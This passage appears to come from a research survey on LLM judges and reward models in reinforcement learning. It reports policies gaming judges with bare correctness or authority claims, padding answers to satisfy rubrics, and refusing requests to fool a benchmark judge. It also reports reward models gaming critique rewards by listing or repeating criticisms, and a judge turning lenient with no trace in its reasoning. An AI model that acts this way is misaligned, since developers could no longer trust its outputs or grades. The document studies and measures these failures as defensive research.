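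The largest effect the researchers highlight was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons in writing before its verdict. It rated 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful answers unsafe under the baseline instructions, but only 23.3% when the notice mentioned release to millions of users. The researchers had expected that notice to make judges stricter. They then searched this judge's reasoning for words related to retraining, removal, release, consequences or strategic caution, and report no matches in 4,560 judgements.

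If that is right, reading the reasoning would not have revealed the cause of the leniency. However, a keyword search can miss paraphrases. The list also included "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance now and then in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so a count of exactly zero raises some doubt about whether the search worked as intended.

The shift was also uneven. In the paper's full tables for the two safety benchmarks, verdicts became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency for each judge and notice, but averaging the entries in the full tables gives 0.3 to 2.6 points. There was no control with an irrelevant notice, so part of the effect could come from adding any text at all. The reasoning judge's answers also involved some randomness.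 A small shift towards leniency seems likely, but it is usually well below the 9.8 points of the highlighted case.

The other two judges gave their one-sentence reason after the verdict, so the reason could not have improved the verdict. The experiment involved no policy, so it is evidence about how far written reasoning explains a verdict, not about how easily a policy can exploit a judge.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

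Because reading the critiques may not reveal a weakness, developers would like to find it before training. Testing the judge alone isn't enough, since a policy can't exploit a weakness that its answers never trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured both the judge and the policy. They considered 14 kinds of empty or deceptive answer, such as stray symbols, random characters and bare claims of correctness. For each kind they measured the judge's false-positive rate on 471 mathematics problems. They also took 4,000 sample answers from the policy to find its propensity, the share of its answers that are of this kind. The product is what they call exposure:

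exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Exposure, the share of answers that use an exploit times the rate at which the judge accepts them, can be multiplied by the number of answers per training step, here 256, to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers claimed authority for their own correctness, and the judge accepted 61% of these, so the expected number was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 per step. Another kind of exploit fooled the judge 90% of the time but made up only 0.59% of answers, or 1.4 rewarded exploits per step. Judging by the false-positive rate alone, we would have expected the policy to exploit the second kind, but it exploited the first, as exposure predicted.

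The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Every judge was given the correct answer for comparison. On its own, the policy produced answers of these kinds in only 19 of 174,760 samples, so the researchers added some to the data for a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a kind's share did not depend on how well it fooled the judges.

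Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without planted answers. They counted an exploit when wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepted rose, as a share of test answers, by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The kind with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the kind with the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the kind with the highest propensity in 2. None of the control runs showed an exploit, but all three runs with the same judge and planted answers did.

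The researchers also calculated how often each measure ranked an exploited weakness above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate 0.937, propensity 0.847 and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers 0.379. The false-positive rate alone is therefore a good warning. Accuracy is misleading, because a score below 0.5 means that policies exploited the more accurate judges more often. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

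In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training began. In four, a rule blocked one kind of answer, and exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of them. The other six started from policies with only two planted kinds of answer, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the prediction was correct in all six.

Exploits appeared in 12 of the 21 main runs on hard problems with planted answers, but in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. This is probably because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts 20% of a group's answers, an accepted exploit has an advantage of about 1.9. If it accepts 64%, the advantage is only about 0.7, because most honest attempts also succeed. So the same weakness in a judge matters more when the policy fails most of its tasks, as in Zhou's experiments.

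Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second kind of exploit appeared later, and in all six the judge accepted it more readily than the first. The measurement also covers only kinds of answer that someone has already listed, and a refusal based on an invented rule wouldn't have been among them. It hasn't been tested on exploits that arise naturally in a large policy.

The seven judges differed in how much they wrote, although the study was not designed to compare them on this. The most resistant, xVerify, has half a billion parameters and gives only a verdict. It accepted each planted text on at most 0.4% of problems. The judge with 97.9% accuracy was told to explain its comparison step by step, but it accepted two of the texts on more than 60% of problems. The judges' training also differed, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. Still, explanations are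 evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to make a judge robust, which fits the mixed effects of step-by-step judging in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### What a stronger judge leaves unsolved

A stronger judge reduces exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with two judges, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges had to write an explanation for each criterion of the rubric before deciding whether the answer met it. These explanations are short critiques, so the experiment compares two critique-writing judges of different strength.

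To measure exploitation, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because credits that only one or two panel members rejected were not counted.

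The 53,447 mistaken credits fell into three groups. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. An example would be giving credit for "gives the arrival time and shows the addition" when the answer gave only a time. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges made these mistakes even though they had to explain each decision.

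Even a judge that applies the rubric well can reward answers that are worse overall. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

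The design of the rubrics is a plausible cause. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material. The trained policy's answers did become longer, with more factual claims and more false ones. The judge's explanations for each criterion can all be accurate and still omit a false claim that no criterion covers. A critique of the whole answer could mention that claim, but this would affect the reward only if the score depended on the critique.

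Overall quality still fell less with the stronger judge. In the comparison across all four runs, it fell by 0.95 points, versus 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. On scientific questions, it fell by 0.31 points, versus 1.65. The exact figures are uncertain because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination, and the judges without rubrics are also language models. But the direction was the same in both subjects and for all three panel members.

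They also propose a warning signal that requires no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then compare how probable those answers are with and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write by default what it would write if shown the rubric. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward was still rising near the end, long after the gap and the panel's score had peaked. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to find what the rubric omits.

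### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without replacing the judge. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step but always keeps at least three. All answers to a prompt in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method draws a new selection the next time the prompt comes up, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time.

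Suppose dropout removes each criterion with 50% probability. One answer leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. Both leads average two points after dropout, but the first is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Broad improvements therefore give a steadier signal than a trick aimed at a single criterion. The researchers present this as intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

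They measured the effect with the two judges from their earlier comparison. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, after the held-out score had peaked, and gives the gap between the judges in percentage points.

| Policy and subject | Held-out score: none / 30% / 50% dropped | Gap: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 40.3 / 38.7 / 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 37.2 / 29.9 / 29.5 |
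| 4B, medical | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 46.9 / 43.2 / 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 46.6 / 40.1 / 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 50.0 / 50.7 / 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 48.1 / 45.2 / 43.9 |

Dropout narrowed the gap in five of the six settings, by up to 7.7 points, but widened it for the smallest policy on medical questions. The improvements on medical questions were small, and each figure comes from a single run. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the held-out score slightly, probably because too few were left to cover everything that matters.

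Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make random removal less effective. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises that to 50%. This variant increased the held-out score further in both subjects and at every model size. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most did worse than no intervention in the medical runs, with a held-out score of 27.0%.

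The training judge's decisions on individual criteria are just as fallible with dropout as without it, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether written explanations would change them. Dropout only slowed the decline in the 8-billion-parameter science runs. By step 600, the held-out score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5%, compared with the 57.4% that dropout averaged later. A developer who can regularly run a good held-out judge may therefore gain more from stopping training in time than from dropout, provided the policy has not learned to fool that judge as well.

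## Correct verdicts with faulty critiques

A judge that compares two answers can be right half the time by guessing. Guessing rarely works in mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang and colleagues, January 2026) found that the models it tested almost never reached a correct result on mathematics problems through invalid reasoning. When models compared two answers, however, the critique didn't match the main points of a human one in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reward model trained on verdicts alone.

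*R-Align* (February 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that the answer uses bullet points. If the better answer has more bullet points in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, a judge that only looks for bullet points scores 80%, which seems respectable. But in training, that judge rewards a policy for adding bullet points rather than for giving better answers, and the policy can add them to any answer. Once all its answers have them, the judge can no longer distinguish a sympathetic answer from a clinical one.

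### Comparing a judge's reasons with a human checklist

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026) measures how many of the experts' reasons a judge also finds. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, used 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts explain their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations for each pair into separate points and dropped vague ones, such as a remark that one answer is better. The resulting checklists have three to seven points, 4.4 on average.

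The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives a verdict. Another model scores how fully those reasons cover each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. The measure is the average over all pairs of:

consistency = sum of the matched scores / number of human points

For one pair of answers, the prompt asked for a story in which characters from the manga *Naruto* explore another planet. The experts faulted the first answer for confusingly giving two characters the name Hinata, straying from the exploration the prompt asked for, and barely developing the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 both preferred the second answer, as the experts did, so verdict accuracy gives them the same credit. Gemini's reasons included that the first answer had a "Hinata dragon" and that the second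 had a better plot. The mention of the dragon scored 0.25 because it touched on the confusion without explaining it, and the other two faults scored nothing. Gemini's consistency was therefore 0.25/3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 identified all three faults and scored 100%.

Another pair shows how a policy could exploit the difference. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The better answer included a heading that said its advertisements were under 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3-mini counted this in its favour without checking any lengths. The larger o3 compared the actual lengths. Both chose the better answer, but o3-mini's consistency was 0% and o3's was 75%. The heading was true, but a policy could put it above an advertisement of any length, and a judge that reasoned like o3-mini would probably reward the claim, as the judge in *OPD Before RL* rewarded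 claims of compliance.

Across 19 models, more accurate judges were generally more consistent, but there were clear exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also much less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. These models all date from early 2026 or before, so newer judges may do better.

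The choice of matching model hardly affects these scores. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced a Qwen model as the matcher, its scores correlated almost perfectly with the Qwen model's. The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators. But a score of 0.4 is not as bad as it looks, partly because judges were limited to five reasons. On a pair with seven human points, even a perfect judge could score only 5/7, or 0.71.

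### Paying for the right reasons

The researchers turned the comparison into a training reward:

reward = average precision × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Average precision is higher when the judge finds more of the human points and lists them earlier. Suppose the checklist has three human points and the judge gives four reasons, of which the first and third match. The fraction of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. Average precision is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human points, or (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. If the third and fourth reasons matched instead, it would be (1/3 + 2/4)/3 = 0.28.

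Both factors were necessary. The judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons when the researchers rewarded only average precision, and its reasons got worse, as measured by the consistency scores, when they rewarded only the verdict.

| Training | HelpSteer3 checklists | Creative-writing checklists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

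The decline would not have shown up in verdict accuracy, because both kinds of training earned almost the same verdict reward throughout. DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the individual reasons by type of flaw. The share of reasons that contained praise for one answer but no comparison with the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. On creative writing, though, the combined reward raised consistency by only 0.014 over the untrained model. The judge may have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention, and less about how to find faults in general.

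Compared with verdict-only training, the combined reward also raised the verdict accuracy of the Qwen3-30B-A3B model, from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench.

Using the judge as a reward model also produced a policy with higher Arena-Hard scores: 69.1% instead of 62.0% on creative writing, and 21.2% instead of 19.1% on hard prompts, where the confidence intervals overlap. The creative writing gain is only suggestive, because Liu and colleagues' policy had fooled the same benchmark's judge on creative writing by refusing requests.

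### How often a correct verdict has a faulty critique

*R-Align* more simply checks whether each critique names the decisive difference between the two answers. Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference critique. For HelpSteer3, it merges three experts' reviews. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, which have no written reviews, it is told which answer is better and explains why. Gemini 3 Pro then rejects the judge's critique if it is vague, contradicts the reference or misses the main point.

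The researchers count how many of a judge's correct verdicts have a critique that fails this check. They also calculate what they call a fidelity score, the share of all pairs for which both the verdict and the critique are right:

fidelity = verdict accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a faulty critique)

RRM-32B, an open reward model with 32 billion parameters, gives the correct verdict on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts have a faulty critique. Its fidelity, the share of all pairs where the verdict is correct and the critique is not faulty, is 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%. The table compares RRM-32B with other judges.

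| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Faulty critiques, HelpSteer3 | Faulty critiques, RewardBench 2 | Faulty critiques, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
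| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, these judges differ in accuracy by at most six points, but their rates of faulty critiques range from 6% to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro's rates are probably too low, because it wrote the references and graded its own critiques against them. The researchers compared its decisions with those of human annotators and found good agreement, but only on 53 critiques, all by Qwen3-14B, so the comparison couldn't test whether Gemini is lenient towards itself. They also conclude that reasoning before the verdict reduces faulty critiques. That holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with reasoning on all three benchmarks.

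Their training reward is strict:

reward = 1 if the verdict is correct and the critique passes, otherwise 0

GPT-OSS-120B checks the critiques during training because Gemini 3 Pro would cost too much. Its own critiques often fail, but comparing a critique with a reference is easier than writing a critique, and its decisions agreed fairly well with Gemini's.

Verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of faulty critiques from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training with the strict reward raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the share of faulty critiques to 29.2%. For Qwen3-8B, verdict-only training hardly changed the share of faulty critiques (45.8% before, 44.6% after), while the strict reward lowered it to 34.6%.

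### Do better critiques lead to better policies?

*R-Align* bases its case largely on how policies perform after training with different reward models. It compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, although RRM-32B produced many more faulty critiques. Each served as the reward model for a policy that started from Qwen3-8B. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The policies' average scores correlated almost perfectly with their reward models' fidelity and only weakly with their accuracy.

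Much of this contrast comes from a single run, the one with RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced by far the worst policy. The right-hand column shows the correlations for the other six reward models, recalculated from the scores in the paper.

| Measure | Published correlation | Without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
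| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Fidelity, RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy, PPE | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity, PPE | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity is the better predictor on every benchmark, but with only six reward models, a difference such as 0.81 versus 0.90 could easily be chance. Two of the six were trained with the strict reward and also led to the best policies, so the correlation partly repeats that result. The collapse with RRM-32B shows that accuracy can miss a serious problem, but the faulty critiques may not have caused it, because RRM-32B also differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training.

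Averaged over eight benchmarks, the policy scored 57.6 when trained with the 8-billion-parameter verdict-only reward model and 59.7 when trained with its *R-Align* counterpart. With the 14-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. Across both sizes and all eight benchmarks, *R-Align* did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one. Its worst result was on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where the policy scored 26.9 with the smaller *R-Align* reward model, 30.3 with the verdict-only one and 32.0 before this training.

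The policy's largest gains over its starting point were on WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, which all use language models as graders. On the three mathematics and science tests, both *R-Align* policies ended slightly below their starting points, though mostly above the verdict-only policies. The strict reward therefore seems to make a reward model somewhat more useful, by about two points on average. There is much weaker support for the broader claim that fidelity predicts policy quality and accuracy does not.

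### How reward models gamed the comparison

A reward model that is itself rewarded for good critiques can exploit that reward. Wang and colleagues saw this happen twice.

The researchers tested several automatic ways to judge whether a critique was sound, using 49 critiques they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was correct, and 92% of the time when it extracted the critique's main points and compared them with those of a human critique. The same change raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 49% to 86%, so they chose this cheaper model for training.

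There are several ways to turn such a comparison into a number. Suppose the human critique makes four points and the reward model makes five, three of which match. Recall is the share of the human points that the reward model found, 3/4. Precision is the share of its own points that match, 3/5. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this case F1 is 0.67. If the reward model instead makes 20 points and matches all four human ones, recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 4/20 and F1 to 0.33.

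The researchers first rewarded recall, and the reward model learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell. Switching to F1 removed the incentive to write unlimited criticisms, but in longer runs the reward model began to repeat the same ones. Its outputs became very long, and the reward for critiques kept rising while the reward for verdicts fell.

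Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition increased the reward. A likely reason is that GPT-5-mini counted every copy as another match. Suppose the human critique makes three points and the reward model makes six, two of which match. Precision is 2/6, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.44. If the reward model repeats each matching point twice, six of its ten points appear to match. Precision rises to 0.6 and F1 to 0.63, although the critique contains nothing new. The researchers rewarded a critique only if F1 exceeded 0.5, so in this example repetition would earn the whole bonus.

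Their fix was to instruct the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. The one-to-one matching in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* should also prevent this exploit, since a copy has no human point left to match. But average precision never falls when a judge adds reasons to the end of its list, and the researchers limited the number of reasons in tests but not in training. A judge could therefore still gain from listing many guesses.

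Wang and colleagues' full reward has four levels:

- −1 if the output has an invalid format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is correct but the critique falls short
- 1 + λ if the verdict is correct and the critique's F1 score exceeds 0.5

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A critique adds no reward when the verdict is wrong, so the reward model can't make up for bad verdicts with critiques that resemble the human ones. This reward is milder than the one in *R-Align*, which gives no reward for a correct verdict with a faulty critique.

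Only the HelpSteer3 part of the training data came with human critiques. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus. The researchers had to keep retraining this predictor during the run, because its accuracy otherwise declined as the reward model's critiques changed. Results were worse than with verdict-only training when there was no predictor and the bonus applied only to pairs with human critiques.

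With verdict-only training, the 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 61.6% accuracy on seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the critique bonus, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

The improvement is clearer when the reward model selects among answers. It had to choose the best of eight programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a benchmark that scores programs by running tests, so a faulty program could not pass by being persuasive. The selected programs passed 86.0% of the time with the critique bonus and 75.0% with verdict-only training. A single program without any selection passed 77.1% of the time, so the verdict-only reward model did slightly worse than no selection.

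The researchers also trained one policy with each reward model and had four other models compare the policies' answers. On average, the policy trained with the critique bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its lead was 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro judged but less than six points with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. Its answers were shorter than the other policy's, so the lead can't be explained by judges preferring longer answers.

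### EnGRICH: from critiques to criteria

Human critiques are expensive, and a single score uses little of what they contain. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) uses them to train a helper model that writes a short list of key points for any pair of answers. Its training set has 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 come with human critiques. A second helper reads the judge's critique and labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect, where incorrect means that the critique misstates it. With m, u and e as the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is:

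score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two of four key points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. Omitting the misstated point as well would raise the score to 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67, so a judge scores higher by omitting a point than by getting it wrong. Repeating a point doesn't raise the score, because each key point receives only one label. Criticisms that concern none of the key points don't enter the formula, so an invented fault lowers the score only if it contradicts a key point.

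The judge's reward is 1 plus a multiple of this score for a correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong one. The helper that writes key points also continues to learn. On pairs without a human critique, its reward is higher when its key points lead to higher scores for critiques with correct verdicts than for critiques with wrong ones. After training, the judge works without either helper.

The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for judges built from two models. The researchers retrained the earlier methods on their own data, so this is the most direct comparison available.

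| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict and consistency with human reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The older methods did little or no better than verdict-only training. The consistency reward was at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques and so could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues' method could use all of them, but it gained only 0.3 points with one model and lost 0.2 with the other. The researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than the older ones, as often happens, but the results suggest that the gains reported in the original papers depend a good deal on the set-up.

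Human critiques alone don't explain *EnGRICH*'s advantage either. When the researchers stopped training the key-point writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, lower than with verdict-only training. The key-point writer evidently also had to train on the other 48,000 pairs, which were labeled only with the answer people preferred.

The critique score improved the critiques. With it in the reward, 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had a critique that disagreed with the human one on the main points, compared with 26% without it. The *EnGRICH* judge was also a better reward model than the verdict-only judge. A policy that started at 84.8% on IFEval fell to 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge and rose to 87.1% with the *EnGRICH* judge. The gain is modest, but the policy couldn't have got it by persuading a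 judge, because IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows its instructions.

### Sound critiques that differ from the trusted one

All these methods treat a critique as faulty when it differs too much from a trusted one. But two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. *R-Align* acknowledges this and argues that it matters little in practice, because strong models such as GPT-5 rarely fail the check. It reasons that if many explanations were equally good, strong judges would often choose a different one from the reference.

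The reply is somewhat convincing where one answer contains a plain error, but less so for matters of taste. The references also came from a language model, so other language models may agree with them because they explain things in similar ways. Comparisons with human checklists seem to show much less convergence, since the best judges recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. The two results are compatible, because *R-Align* checks only for the decisive reason, while a checklist includes minor ones. We can't say how far below human level 40% is without knowing how many of one expert's points another expert would recover.

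For the creative-writing checklists in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, three annotators judged each of 350 pairs, and the researchers removed 143 pairs on which the annotators disagreed. A policy will still produce answers that people disagree about, and for those answers there may be no single critique to trust. Wang and colleagues likewise caution that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit people in other regions or cultures.

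In one published example, the judge, GPT-5, makes a sound point that the trusted critique lacks. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and one answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5 gives four reasons for preferring the rival answer. Three match the three points on the human checklist, and the other is that the answer about Howe overlooks Douglas Hurd, who did serve in Thatcher's cabinet. One annotator had mentioned that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the model that compiled the checklist discarded the remark as extraneous.

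GPT-5's consistency was still 100%, because the measure counts only the human points, but the training reward would have been lower. With matches in first, third and fourth place, average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81, whereas without the remark about Hurd it would have been 1. Training on this pair would therefore teach a judge to leave out a true and relevant criticism, or at least to move it to the end of the list.

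## Checking whether the faults named in a critique exist

Checking a critique against the answer itself, rather than against a trusted critique, avoids penalising a true criticism that the trusted critique lacks. Meta-verification is a second check of whether the faults a critique names exist and whether they justify its verdict. It needs no trusted critique, so developers can use it on answers that no expert has reviewed.

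### A proof checker that could invent faults

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs. A program can't reliably grade proofs by checking the final number, because many proofs don't have one and bad reasoning can still lead to a correct one. The researchers therefore needed a reward model that could find mistakes in a proof without a reference solution.

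This proof checker is a critique-based reward model. It reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults and ends with a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound argument with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0. For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The reward in reinforcement learning was:

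reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Like other verdict-only rewards, this reward lets the checker invent a fault and still earn the full reward if its score is right. Invented faults are especially harmful in this system because the proof writer can use the checker's analyses to revise its work. It may then rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

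### Training the meta-verifier

Mathematicians graded a set of the checker's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks each named fault against the proof. Its instructions define the grades:

- 0 if none of the named faults holds up
- 0.5 if some hold up and others don't
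- 0.5 if they all hold up, but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the faults
- 1 if the analysis has none of these problems

The researchers then trained the checker with this grade as an extra factor:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's grade

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score gets no reward if every fault cited to support it is invented. The checker was also trained on the mathematicians' grades, so the resulting model could both check critiques and assign grades.

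On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the checker predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. The analyses apparently became more truthful, but the grades came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the reward, and the paper reports no expert grades for the later analyses. The checker could also have kept its grade high by naming only faults it was sure of, which would make its analyses more reliable but less complete.

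### One real fault, one invented and one missed

In a longer version of the train question, the train leaves at 9:40, the journey takes 85 minutes, and the passenger then walks for 20 minutes to her office. Does she get there by 11:20? The answer reads: "Eighty-five minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so the train arrives at 10:55. After the walk it is 11:10, so yes." Both additions are wrong. The train arrives at 11:05, and 20 minutes after 10:55 is 11:15, not 11:10. The passenger reaches her office at 11:25, which is too late, so an expert scores the answer 0.

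Suppose a critique also gives the answer 0 and names two faults. It says that the train arrives at 11:05 and that the answer wrongly converts 85 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes. The meta-verifier redoes the addition and confirms that the answer's arrival time is wrong. It then looks for the conversion, finds "1 hour 25 minutes" and rejects that criticism. The critique doesn't mention the walk, so nothing prompts the meta-verifier to check the other addition.

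The table applies DeepSeek's rules to this critique and to four alternatives, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Faults named in the critique | Score given | Meta-verifier's grade | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real, one invented | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One real | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both real | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the invented fault doubles the reward, but adding the missed one does not change it. Meta-verification therefore measures the precision of the criticisms but not their recall.

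The critique in the last row approves the answer and still gets the top grade, because the meta-verifier's instructions require it to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. During training, the expert's score makes up for this, since approving a proof that deserves 0 earns no reward. Once the checker is in use, there is no expert's score, and an approving critique gives the meta-verifier nothing to check. Meta-verification alone therefore can't catch failures like those of Zhou's trained policies, which produced wrong answers that judges accepted.

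### Rewarding a proof writer for admitting its errors

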